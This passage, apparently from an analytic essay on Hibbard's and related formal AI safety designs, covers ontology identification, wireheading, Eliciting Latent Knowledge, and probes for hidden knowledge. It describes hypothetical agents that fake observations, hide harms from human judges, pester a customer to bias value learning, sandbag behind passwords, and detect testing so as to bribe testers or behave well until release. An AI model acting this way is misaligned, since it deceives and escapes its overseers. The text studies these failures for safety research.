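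The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* describes a possible solution. Suppose the designers know only classical physics and allow the agent to consider only universes made of classical atoms. Each atom in the model has a type and a list of the atoms bonded to it. If carbon is type 6, the designers can count the type-6 atoms that are bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

The agent then sees experimental evidence of nuclear physics. It cannot consider a universe made of protons and neutrons, so its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what its webcam shows. The agent still predicts its observations correctly, but it now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the supposed universe around the computer and places no value on the diamonds its designers can see.

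A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. The entry calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports no known formula for it. Rebinding can also raise questions about value. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the old definition doesn't settle whether it counts. People face a similar question when they ask how far their concern for persons should extend to chimpanzees, which share some of the relevant mental abilities but not others.

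According to the entry, the problem will probably arise in practice long before an agent discovers new physics, because the agent may first find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A realistic agent would also describe the same thing at several levels. It might think of an aeroplane's wings when it studies flight and of atoms when it does chemistry, and its goal would have to stay the same across all of these levels.

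The entry also considers limiting the agent to dynamic Bayesian networks, one of the two kinds of model in Hibbard's 2012 paper. These networks represent causes, so designers could refer to the cause of a picture of a diamond. Similarly, in Hibbard's second world, "the cause of the reading when the box is off" would pick out s and exclude o. But a real photograph has many causes, including the lamp, the lens and perhaps another photograph. The network might also need to simulate some other program to predict well, and the diamond would then be hidden inside that program.

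The agent could ask its programmers whenever it becomes unclear what in its model matches what it is meant to value, but it must first be able to find the programmers in that model. If it identifies people by their carbon atoms, it may lose track of the programmers and the diamonds at the same time. The programmers could instead inspect the model themselves, but they might have to repeat this after every major change.

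### Asking modelled people

Hibbard's later design avoids much of this difficulty by having modelled people score possible futures. The agent doesn't have to find a variable that means "healthy" or "free", because a modelled person can judge the future directly.

The agent still needs to find each person in its model, which it does through the channel its surrogates used to talk to them. The designers built that channel, so they know which inputs and outputs belong to whom. This makes finding a person much easier than finding a hidden variable. However, the design also gives a score of 0 to anyone on the list who has died, so the agent must recognise death in the model. This is harder because a person who has stopped answering may only have switched off the device.

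The price of this approach is that the judges know only what they are shown. Suppose a factory is poisoning a village's water. The agent's model represents the poison, because without it the model would predict the villagers' health badly. Ana visits three possible futures:

| Future | What Ana sees | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| The factory closes | healthy people, clear water, a modest income | 0.80 |
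| The factory stays open | sick people, clear water, a good income | 0.30 |
| The factory stays open and the sick move elsewhere | healthy people, clear water, a good income | 0.85 |

The agent chooses the third future. Its model contains the fact that would change Ana's mind, but the utility function does not require the agent to show it to her. The agent also evaluates every later step, so a harm lowers the scores only once it becomes visible.

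Hibbard knew of no other way to extract people's values from a learned model, so his proposal works around the identification problem without solving it.

### What people's values refer to

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives a starker example of the same weakness. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If one world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, the person ranks it as highly as a world without one. If the pictures do show mass graves, they probably show them in news broadcasts. The person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may learn to prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

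Wentworth traces the error to confusing the value of a world with someone's estimate of that value. People care about things they only infer, such as whether a smiling person is really happy, and about people they will never meet. These are latent variables, which are part of a person's model of the world but are not directly observed. In a standard expected utility calculation, the person's choices depend only on their estimates of these variables.

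Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures wouldn't solve the problem, because they would have to predict the consequences themselves, often less accurately than the AI could. Some actions might not fit their understanding of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have before modern science. Watching what people do reveals even less about some of their values. Someone may care about the happiness of a stranger whose life they cannot affect, but no choice they make will show it.

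Another difficulty is that people's models may be wrong. Wentworth imagines a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, while one that uses a better model will find no ghosts in it. De Blanc's agent has to translate a goal from its own old model into its new one, whereas Wentworth's AI has to translate from a person's model, which it cannot read directly and which may include things that do not exist.

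Wentworth thinks some concepts are less fragile. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs in many places, so examining one tree gives information about others. Even an alien with a very different model might recognise that pattern and find it useful for prediction. If most of what people care about is like this, a capable learner may well represent it. Designers would still need a way to find the representation and make the agent's goal depend on it.

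### Two reporters that agree in training

One reply is that a system that has learned human language could tell people what its model contains. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine whether training could produce honest answers. In their example, an AI operates a building called the SmartVault to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose forecasts look good. Some of those plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

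The predictor could hardly forecast the picture correctly without representing the theft in some way. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right:

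- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For example, the predictor may record what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports which description fits.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.

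The translator and the simulator give different answers only when the video would fool a person. People cannot label those cases correctly, so the training examples don't favour the translator. If people mislabel some examples, the examples favour the simulator, which reproduces the mistakes.

Like the direct translator, De Blanc's φ turns states of a new model into states of one that people understand. Hibbard's modelled judges are more like the human simulator. The agent calculates how Ana would score a future after seeing and hearing part of it, so her score has the same weakness as an answer from the simulator. Hibbard chose this arrangement because it needs no translation.

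Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would reliably produce the translator. They treat the search as a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker looks for a plausible case where it fails. These are some of the rounds:

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Let people who know how they tampered with the camera label the videos | The reporter may learn to detect every trick a person could devise, but still miss tricks that rely on knowledge no person has |
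| Use AI assistants to improve the labellers' understanding | Machine training may discover useful facts more cheaply than any process people can follow |
| Give people the model that predicts best | It may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond |
| Prefer simpler reporters | Translating from a very large model may be more complicated than imitating a person |
| Prefer reporters that need only the early stages of the predictor's calculation | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the theft will happen |

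In a later round, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could score well by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find believable.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues looked for methods that work in the worst case because they feared that a method suited to the systems of the time might suddenly fail as AI improved. They thought they might still be able to favour the translator by preferring faster reporters, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, and they hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

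They also doubted that the problem would look much like a scientific revolution. They worried more about models that mix recognisable concepts with calculations that have no short explanation in human terms. The large language models of 2021 already seemed to them to contain both.

### Finding human concepts in trained models

Researchers can test some of this directly in language models. A common tool is a probe, a simple formula fitted to the numbers inside a model, which may reveal what the model represents regardless of its output. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that probes have recovered information about what is true even without labelled examples. It concludes that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

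*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an influential 2023 test in which Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes in the middle layers often recovered the correct knowledge independently of the final answer. This is encouraging for the direct translator, because the models had kept a representation of the truth separate from what they reported.

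*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduces three families of models trained to keep secrets, including one that conceals a word and one that conceals the user's gender. The paper tests techniques that use only a model's replies and others that examine its internal workings, and finds that they can improve an auditor's chance of discovering the secret.

*MechELK* (2026) shows what a broader test involves. It covers three open models, two with about 8 billion and 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Its three sets of questions are:

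- 817 questions in 38 categories to which models trained on human text tend to give false answers;
- 1,200 factual questions for quirky models;
- 400 scenarios involving deception.

As well as the share of correct answers it recovers, the study measures how often the method reports hidden knowledge where there is none.

False alarms of this kind matter more when an agent uses a probe to choose its actions, so a probe that is accurate enough for an auditor may be a poor utility function. Suppose a probe for "the patient is healthy" wrongly passes only 2% of the plans that leave a patient ill. An agent that searches through 1,000 such plans will find about 20 that pass, and if any of them is easier than real treatment, the agent may choose it.

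The experimenters also have an advantage that Hibbard's designers would lack, since they usually know the hidden answer and in many cases put it there themselves. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites an argument that censored language models are a more natural test, because the knowledge they withhold is real. It also describes a study of models that hide their abilities, for example by performing well only when given a password. Researchers recovered almost all of the hidden performance by training the models on worked examples from a weaker model, then using that weaker model to reward them. This works when the weaker model is capable enough at the task to recognise good work, but in the hardest SmartVault cases, neither people nor their assistants can tell a good answer from a bad one.

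Language models also learn from human writing, which makes them much more likely to represent human concepts. Hibbard's first-stage agent would share this advantage because it observes conversations. A robot that learned only from cameras and microphones would be less likely to divide the world as people do.

Even if an agent correctly matches what it is meant to value to something in its model, that match must still hold as the agent learns more. *MechELK* checks whether it finds similar internal directions when researchers reword a question. To detect a lost match, researchers would have to compare the directions found in successive versions of a model, including versions that represent the world in a new way.

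## How did other formal proposals of the period differ?

Between 2011 and 2014, several researchers proposed alternatives to AIXI's reward, and most were working on the same problem as Hibbard. Their designs differ in what utility depends on, why faked observations would not raise it, and how much the designers must specify before the agent starts.

| Design | Utility depends on | Why faking observations would not pay | What designers must supply |
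|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's model-based agent | the states of the most probable model | the model includes the agent's own tampering | a specification and a matching procedure |
| Dewey's observation-utility maximiser | the whole history of actions and observations | only if the utility function marks down tampering | a utility for every history |
| Dewey's value learner | the history, through a pool of candidate utility functions | only if the candidates and the rule for evidence discount tampering | the pool and a rule for what counts as evidence |
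| Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent | how much the history rules out | the agent learns nothing from its own fakes | candidate environments and their weights |
| Mennen's AIXI variant | the environment program and the agent's actions | utility depends on what the program does, whatever it shows | a way to judge every possible program |

### Dewey's value learners

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* criticised reward maximisers and offered two replacements. The simpler one, the observation-utility maximiser, assigns a utility to each complete history h up to some final step:

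best action = argmax over a of sum over h of P(h | h_now, a) · u(h)

Here h_now is the history so far, and P(h | h_now, a) is the probability that it will become h if the agent takes action a. The agent applies u itself rather than receiving a reward from outside. The robot that minds two dogs, for example, would apply u to the record of what it had done and seen.

In April 2011 Hibbard argued on a mailing list that Dewey's agent, which maximises a utility function u, was equivalent to a reward maximiser. If every reward were zero until the last step, and the last reward equalled the utility of the whole history, the two agents would behave identically. Dewey replied that rewards come from the environment by definition, so nobody can simply declare them equal to a formula. Dewey seems right, because a reward maximiser has a reason to take over whatever sends the signal, while Dewey's agent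 judges each possible future by its current u. But if u gives a high score to pictures of sleeping dogs, Dewey's agent could still satisfy it by showing its own camera a recording.

Writing a good u for every history is a hopeless job, so Dewey's second agent starts with a pool of candidates and learns which one is right:

best action = argmax over a of sum over h of P(h | h_now, a) · [sum over u in the pool of P(u | h) · u(h)]

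P(u | h) is the probability that u is the correct utility function, given everything that happens in h. The agent therefore judges each future using what it would have learned about its goal by then.

The essay *Value learners & wireheading* shows why this matters with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The customer is either at home or at work, and the drone considers the two equally likely. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out where the customer is costs 0.1. By its present mixed values, the drone scores 0.5 for flying to either place. Finding out first would score 0.4, because on those values neither destination is better than the other, whatever it learns. If it uses the values it would have after finding out, the score is 0.9, so it asks and delivers the sandwich properly. (Armstrong's "cake or death" agent has the same choice to make.)

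Hibbard's objection that the pool amounts to one fixed utility function is easy to check, because the sum in square brackets depends only on h:

ū(h) = sum over u in the pool of P(u | h) · u(h)

If the customer truthfully texts "home" and the drone flies there, ū is 1 before costs. If the drone flies to the office instead, ū is 0. Without a text or any other evidence, ū is 0.5 for either destination. Designers could in principle have written out this whole list at the start, and *Value learners & wireheading* reaches the same conclusion. So the value learner is an observation-utility maximiser with a more convenient way of writing u, because "believe the customer's text" is much shorter than a score for every history. But the difficulty is now in specifying P(u | h), and Dewey's scheme relies on the designers to say what counts as evidence.

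If an agent's rule for evidence is careless, the agent can steer what it learns. For example, if the office is further away, a drone's correct delivery there might be worth only 0.7. Asking the customer honestly is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.75. If the drone can pester the customer into texting "home" wherever the customer is, and its rule accepts the text, its expected value rises to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

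A well-behaved P(u | h) treats such a text like a green light taped over a patient's monitor, so "home" stays at 0.5. According to the essay, this is reassuring only if designers understand and trust the whole of ū. A rough starting function combined with rules for updating it may develop in surprising directions. As a test, the essay suggests imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing it would have positive expected utility for the agent, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only job is to flag pictures of the digit 9.

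The essay's remedy is to have the agent predict changes in its values using a model that leaves out its influence on them. The drone would then expect "home" half the time, however much it pestered. The essay calls this "a sort of weird doublethink", because the agent knows that it does have an influence. Armstrong, who named the wider problem motivated value selection, traces it to a difference between learning values and learning facts. A value learner already has values, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones.

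Approximation causes more trouble. An agent that always looks N steps ahead will care tomorrow about a step it ignores today. Like an agent whose discount isn't constant, it would gain by rewriting its later self, so that it looks only N − 1 steps ahead, then N − 2, and so on. A commenter on the essay compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due after that. In two years the hedonist will start worrying about the debt, which spoils the plan, so a cleverer plan would include a way to stop the worrying.

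### Agents that only want to know

Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents need far less from their designers. The version in the 2011 delusion-box paper has utility −ρ(h), so it prefers histories that were improbable in advance. Orseau defined a second version that same year, with utility −log ρ(h).

The logarithm changes how much each discovery adds to the agent's utility. Suppose every useful observation rules out half of the remaining possibilities. The first observation lowers ρ(h) from 1 to 1/2, so the utility −ρ(h) rises by 0.5, but the eleventh raises it by only about 0.0005. With the utility −log₂ ρ(h), each halving adds one bit, however much the agent already knows.

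Both versions assume a deterministic environment, and random noise distracts them, just as it distracted the agents in *AIXIjs*. Suppose the dog-minding robot has two equally probable models of what is happening in the kitchen, and an untuned radio whose hiss is as unpredictable as one coin toss per step. With the logarithmic utility, looking into the kitchen is worth one bit once, while listening to the radio is worth one bit at every step.

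In 2013 Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter dealt with this by measuring how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Looking into the kitchen takes the agent from 50–50 between the two models to certainty about one, which still scores one bit. The hiss is equally likely under both models, so hearing it leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged and scores zero.

Knowledge-seeking agents need no special rule against tampering, and they are easy to specify because nobody has to describe dogs, health or happiness. But leaving these out also makes them bad servants, since a knowledge-seeking robot would treat dissecting the dogs as one more informative experiment.

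### The LessWrong exchange of 2012

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, posted on the forum LessWrong in late 2012, Heinisch described AIXI as watching bars on a screen. AIXI acts to make the bars as high as possible and has no reason to connect them with anything in the world. Heinisch, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute (MIRI's earlier name), proposed replacing the sum of rewards with a utility for the whole sequence of actions and perceptions. This is mathematically equivalent to Dewey's observation-utility maximiser.

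Heinisch calls the approach strictly harder than using rewards, because someone has to write the function in advance, and also strictly safer. The first claim is fair, but the second holds only if the designers choose the function well. The sum of the rewards is itself a function of the history, and an agent with that function is just as dangerous as one that uses rewards.

In a second post that November, Heinisch proposed a definition of wireheading. An agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, measured against reality, and a substitute utility, measured against its model of reality. It wireheads *itself* if it deliberately creates or looks for such gaps. By this definition, a model-based agent can be wireheaded even with every sensor intact. An agent that sedates a patient because its "healthy" variable actually tracks quietness would be an example.

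In 2013, Hibbard took a different approach to wireheading, starting from the rat and its lever. A reward-driven agent in a delusion box is precisely analogous to the rat, because its action raises its own reward. An agent without a reward signal can have no exact equivalent, and Hibbard treated the delusion box as the natural extension of the term to such agents. This narrower usage has the advantage that one can check for wireheading without knowing the agent's "true" utility. Yudkowsky commented on Heinisch's post that an AI in this position is doing exactly what its definition requires, and that only the programmers' intentions make it a case of wireheading.

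Yudkowsky also made Hibbard's central point in different terms. His example was an AI in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The AI should maximise the number of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could express this goal using only the cells that touch the AI's sensors. The AI can instead use its history of sensor readings to update a model of the grid, and its utility function can count gliders in that model. He warned that plausible small errors in this extra step might still reintroduce wireheading.

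Heinisch's first post also asked what an agent should do if its utility function is going to change. One commenter proposed a small game in which the agent sends a signal, A or B, a program then alters the agent's utilities, and the agent sends a second signal.

| Signals sent | Original utility | Utility after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
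| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Heinisch had described three agents. The first plans as though its present goal will last, so it sends A, hoping for 10, but the changed agent then sends B, and the result is worth −1 by the original goal. The second adds up whatever utility it will have at each step. The third judges by its final utility function, so it sends A on purpose and gets 10 by the new standard. Heinisch preferred the second agent, but conceded that it might agree to become a simpleton in return for permanent maximum utility, depending on how much time it had left and how badly the change would harm its present goal.

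The discussion produced a fourth agent, which keeps its original goal but foresees that its later self will not share it. It sends B because its later self will then also send B, for a utility of 1. This is essentially the "realistic" agent that Everitt and colleagues defined four years later. It is also a counterexample to another commenter's argument that any physical machine has to compute some internal measure and will therefore always end up tampering with it. That argument holds for the third agent, but the fourth would predict the tampering and score it by its present goal, and that score may well be lower.

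Mennen replied that December with *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*. Heinisch's function still depends only on the agent's observations and actions. It could punish actions that look like wireheading, but its instructions would have to be perfect because the agent would exploit any flaw. Mennen instead made utility depend on the environment program q and the agent's actions, and wrote that this left no danger of wireheading. According to a later note, Nick Hay had a similar formulation in 2005, and Hibbard's solution looked fairly different.

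Heinisch had two objections in the comments. One was that Mennen's proposal is a special case of the history-based one. After some correction of the weights, they agreed on what amounts to this formula, with both sums running over the programs that fit h:

u(h) = [sum over q of 2^−|q| · U(q, actions in h)] / [sum over q of 2^−|q|]

Suppose the robot hears silence and two programs fit its history. In one, 10 bits long, the dogs are asleep (utility 1). In the other, 12 bits long, they have escaped (utility 0). The first has four times the weight, so u(h) is 0.8. This value is a function of the history, as Heinisch said, and so is Hibbard's u(h), which averages over the hidden states of a single program. Whether a utility function is safe therefore depends on whether its calculation uses a model of the dogs, which can't be determined from the label "history-based".

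Heinisch also objected that Mennen's function helps only if someone can specify which environments contain delusion boxes. Mennen thought AIXI could handle this because it considers both the program in which things are as they seem and the one that only sends the same observations. AIXI does consider both, but it relies on U to distinguish them. If U treats a stored picture of the dogs as the dogs themselves, considering every program will not help, so Heinisch's objection to the specification still holds.

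### Rules, proofs and Bostrom's book

Most earlier work on machine ethics started from moral rules and asked how a program could follow them. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who edited a 2011 collection on the subject, had built a program that inferred an ethical principle from a few medical dilemmas about when a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. People described each case to the program as a short list of numbers, such as how much an option would harm the patient. Such a program has no sensors to falsify, and it doesn't face the identification problem because people have already identified the relevant features of each case.

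Hibbard's case against rules begins with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot, in order of priority, to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself. Hibbard argues that these laws fail because a criminal can divide up a crime so that no single robot knows it is doing harm, and a robot may be wrong about who is human. If a gunman is about to shoot someone, the robot may have to harm one person or let another come to harm. The word "harm" is also vague. Hibbard imagines a corporate AI that is told to maximise profits without harming anyone. It asks whether driving a hard bargain counts as harm, and points out that too much generosity would ruin the shareholders. In the 2015 interview with MIRI, Hibbard added the real example of the US Supreme Court, which was then considering the meaning of four words in a health-care law of 363,086 words.

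Hibbard proposes scoring each history by the rules broken in it, which resolves such conflicts but changes what the rules mean. Asimov's first law takes absolute priority over the second, whereas a designer using Hibbard's expected utilities can only penalize violations heavily. Suppose a history in which someone comes to harm scores 0, disobeying an order scores 0.9, and obeying harmlessly scores 1. The agent will then obey an order that carries up to a 10% chance of harming someone. Raising the 0.9 to 0.999 reduces the tolerated risk to 0.1%, but no score below 1 eliminates it. People may prefer this, since a robot that refused every risk could never drive anyone to hospital.

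Hibbard also answers the objection that some goods cannot be compared. He argues that societies already compare such goods when they decide how much to spend on schools and how much on health care. He adds that if people don't give a powerful AI a complete set of preferences, some non-human process will fill the gaps.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a proof-based agent, which acts only when it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. The goal is a statement about the world, so the agent does not directly seek pleasant observations. However, its designers must give it an exact theory of the world to use in its proofs.

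The difficulty comes when an agent wants to build a successor that reasons in the same formal theory, T. The agent knows that the successor will act only on what T proves, so to approve it, the agent needs to know that whatever T proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only if it already proves X. If T could prove this for every X, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but that successor's own successor must use a still weaker one. If the original agent starts with five levels of trust, the line ends after five successors.

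Hibbard argues that theories of AI can avoid the technical problems of infinite sets by using only finite ones. For a finite world, a computer can in principle settle any question by checking every case, without needing a proof in T that T is reliable. But checking every case the successor might meet would defeat the purpose of building a cleverer successor. Hibbard told MIRI that logical deduction offers a better chance of proving an AI safe than statistical learning does, but that he knew of no compelling system based on deduction.

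Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, the same year as Hibbard's book, and had far more readers. It discusses many of the same problems in prose. Hibbard notes that Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" refers to what Hibbard calls corrupting the reward generator. Bostrom surveys many ways to limit an AI's abilities or shape its motives, but doesn't develop any of them into a full design. In one of the few formal passages, Bostrom rewrites Dewey's value learner so that the utility functions apply to possible worlds instead of histories. Hibbard and Mennen also thought this change was necessary, but the formula doesn't specify how an agent would represent a possible world or recognise what people value in it.

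### Must an agent that can decide have a utility function?

Hibbard chose utility functions over these alternatives for their generality. He told MIRI that if preferences are incomplete or intransitive "the AI agent cannot decide", so a theory of utility maximisers covers every agent that can decide. A utility function can be arbitrarily complicated, but at a 2015 workshop on AI and ethics he had found people assuming that it must be something simple, such as a weighted sum of features.

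A related argument is that advanced AI will have to act as if it maximised expected utility, because other agents could otherwise exploit it, and a competent system would avoid that. For example, an agent with the wrong sort of preferences might accept a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave it with less than it started with. Bales (2023), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, concludes that this argument fails, though he thinks the way it fails is instructive about how to model advanced AI. He recommends using several kinds of model, and sometimes focusing less on an AI's formal decision procedure than on what goals, if any, it is likely to have.

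Hibbard's argument is about being able to choose at all, so Bales does not refute it directly, but it has a similar weakness. Suppose the robot prefers neither a long walk for one dog nor a bath for the other. It isn't indifferent, because it prefers the long walk to a slightly shorter one but doesn't prefer the bath to the shorter walk. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, but it could still choose by tossing a coin, which is what Hibbard recommends for ties.

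The robot might swap the long walk for the bath, then the bath for the short walk, and end up worse off. It can prevent this by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up. It can then decide without complete preferences and without being led into this loss. The book is more careful than the interview here, saying only that such an agent *may* have no way to decide.

In one sense, Hibbard's claim is true of every agent. If any history in which a robot does what it was going to do anyway has utility 1, and all others have utility 0, the robot maximises utility. The same is true of a thermostat, or of a robot that picks at random if the coin tosses are part of the history. Because this description fits any behaviour, it can't be used to predict what an agent will do. The claim is more useful as advice to designers, who may choose to build an agent with an explicit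 utility function and can then prove things about it. It gives them little reason to expect a system built some other way to behave like such an agent.

### Airbags before cars

Michael Littman called the whole context "absurdly speculative", and the variety of these designs lends some support to his objection about airbags and cars. Theorists who couldn't agree on whether utility should attach to rewards, histories, programs or proofs were hardly in a position to design safety measures.

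Besides his reply about speed and fuel, Hibbard told MIRI that AI differs from cars in how much harm an accident could do. No single car would ever carry all of humanity, and pollution from cars builds up slowly enough for people to notice and respond, while a powerful AI might leave no time for that. He added that anyone could already know that future AI will need to know a great deal about individual people to serve them well, and that people will not be able to monitor everything it does.

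He then proposed a test: anyone offering a design should explain how it avoids self-delusion, corruption of the reward generator, and the harmful side effects of pursuing almost any goal, such as seizing resources. The test is useful because it doesn't presuppose his own equations, and rival proposals pass only part of it. Knowledge-seeking agents deal with self-delusion, but nothing in their design addresses seizing resources. Dewey's value learner can resist corruption, but only if its designers have already written a sound rule for evidence. According to Dewey, most people at the 2011 conference understood the argument that powerful reward maximisers would behave badly, but almost none thought the problem was urgent or solvable.

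## Has any of this been built or tested?

Nobody appears to have built one of Hibbard's agents. His software covers only fragments of the theory, such as a search for rival models of a three-variable world and the matching-pennies contest. Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012) ends with a call for implementations that a real computer could run.

In his book, Hibbard suggests that designers could reduce the computation needed to find the best model by adding ready-made functions for physical, biological, economic and social processes to the language in which the agent writes its models. A program's length would include its calls to these functions but not their definitions. If spelling out a law of physics takes 500 bits and calling a ready-made function for it takes 10, the model that makes the call is 490 bits shorter, which gives it a far higher prior probability. This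 might also ease the identification problem, although Hibbard doesn't suggest it. Designers who wrote a function for the spread of disease would know what its variables meant, as long as the agent's model used the function as they intended.

### Hibbard's test environment

Hibbard's plan for testing designs in a simulation has four steps:

1. The agent that only learns, π_model, watches people and their conversations with the surrogates, and produces a model of the world.
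2. Designers place a proposed agent inside that model. Its utility function refers only to the simulation, which has a fixed end date.
3. The agent chooses an action, the model draws an observation at random using the probabilities it has learned, and the two continue in turn until the end date. The computer repeats the run many times, because chance affects the outcome.
4. Once the runs have finished, people inspect the results.

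Hibbard helped develop Vis5D, a program for exploring weather simulations in three dimensions and over time. He wanted to combine its features with those of Google Earth. Testers would be able to zoom in on a simulated street, watch it change over the years, and compare several runs side by side. The system would also calculate statistics about people's future health, wealth and intelligence.

The simulation shows the world the agent expects to bring about, so it can expose a bad goal even if the forecast is wrong. For example, an agent that valued quiet patients would fill the simulated hospitals with sedated people, and testers could see them.

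The test is worse at exposing a bad model, because the agent plans with the same model that stands in for the world. If the model omits a sedative's long-term damage, the simulated patients will never suffer it. Testers also see only the images, sounds and statistics that the system extracts from the model, so they could miss poisoned water for the same reason Ana did. Testing can also miss rare disasters. A disaster that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs.

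### Could a tested agent act on the real world?

The simulation is based on observations of the real world, so the model may include the fact that people have built a test system. The agent could work out from this that it is being tested. If its goal concerned the real world, it might use its simulated actions to manipulate the people who would later watch them. Hibbard therefore insists that the goal concern only the simulation.

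Even then, the agent might try to bribe the testers by writing a message into the simulated world, offering to serve them in the real one if they altered the simulation in its favour. Nobody may therefore look until a run is over, when no tester can do anything to help the agent. The 2012 paper adds that agents in simultaneous simulations might influence one another through their human users.

The paper also sets the agent's utility to 0 at every step after the end date, a condition the book leaves out. This removes any reason for the agent to care about later events, but it distorts the test. A dog-minding robot, for example, would have no reason to leave food for the day after the end date. With a discount of γ = 0.9, steps at least 22 ahead carry less than a tenth of the total weight, so the distortion is mostly confined to the last 22 steps. With γ = 0.99, it extends over about the last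 230. Hibbard recommends running the simulation beyond the period that interests the designers.

Hibbard expected no deception from such an agent. Its goals don't concern the real world, so it would not want to escape from a simulation as a person would, and it has no reason to behave well just to be released. He thought the people running the tests were the greater danger, because they might be tempted to release an AI to serve their own purposes. He compared the problem to guarding nuclear weapons and wanted testers to publish their results.

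The argument about deception is sound for an agent whose utility function its designers wrote. But before they release the agent, they have to replace that function with one about the real world, and the test doesn't show whether the new function binds to the right things. The argument also doesn't apply to a system that acquires its goals through training. If those goals happened to concern the real world, the system would have a reason to behave well until its release.

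Hibbard called these issues subtle and did not claim to have settled them. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a more limited test inside a learned model. Its software starts from a chosen configuration of the environment, imitates a trained agent's actions, and predicts whether the episode will end in failure. Hibbard would have run the proposed agent itself, whereas an imitation is less faithful and may not reproduce the agent's rarer mistakes.

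### Robots that plan towards a picture

Engineers have built agents that plan inside learned models, for reasons that have little to do with Hibbard. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model of the same name that learns from video by predicting a compressed representation of the missing parts instead of their pixels. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict how the arm's actions would change the scene. The robot data included no rewards or labels for success.

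To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The robot looks for the actions that minimise

distance = |P(a1, ..., aT; s, z) − z_goal|

Here z is the representation of the current camera picture, z_goal is the representation of the photograph, s is the position of the arm and gripper, and P is the representation the network predicts after actions a1 to aT. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in P and z_goal. The program samples many action sequences, concentrates on the best ones and samples again. The robot carries out the first action and then plans again, which takes about 16 seconds each time.

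In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) extended this method to models with up to 8 billion parameters, using recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Both groups tested their systems on real robot arms.

| System | Grasping | Picking up and placing | Pictures supplied for pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | cup 65%, box 25% | cup 80%, box 65% | three, including two intermediate stages |
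| RoboJEPA, largest model | 67% | 27% | one, showing the final state |

The pick-and-place results are not directly comparable because RoboJEPA had to find the intermediate stages itself. It also lifted objects in 50% of trials.

These objectives resemble Hibbard's in that the program calculates them from states predicted by a learned model. But V-JEPA 2 encodes each picture separately, and its goal is the encoding of another picture, so it is closer to Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a particular observation. If the robot could hold a photograph of the finished task in front of its camera, and its model predicted the result correctly, holding up the photograph would score about as well as doing the task. This shortcut wasn't available in the experiments, where the planner considered only small gripper movements, up to about 13 centimetres at a time, so V-JEPA 2's successes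 are not evidence about self-delusion.

A picture also leaves out anything that doesn't affect appearance. An opaque cup looks the same whether it is full or empty, and a sleeping dog can look the same as a sick one. Assran and colleagues suggest that language would often be a more natural way to state a goal. People could then ask for a full cup, but the system would still need to identify what in its model represents the cup being full.

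Better prediction helps the robot pursue whatever objective it has. In one of Zholus and colleagues' simulated tasks, the arm had to push an object and return to its starting position, so the goal picture differed from the starting picture only in the object's position. Only models trained with at least about 10^22 arithmetic operations succeeded. Smaller models had the same objective but couldn't predict the effect of pushing well enough to plan for it.

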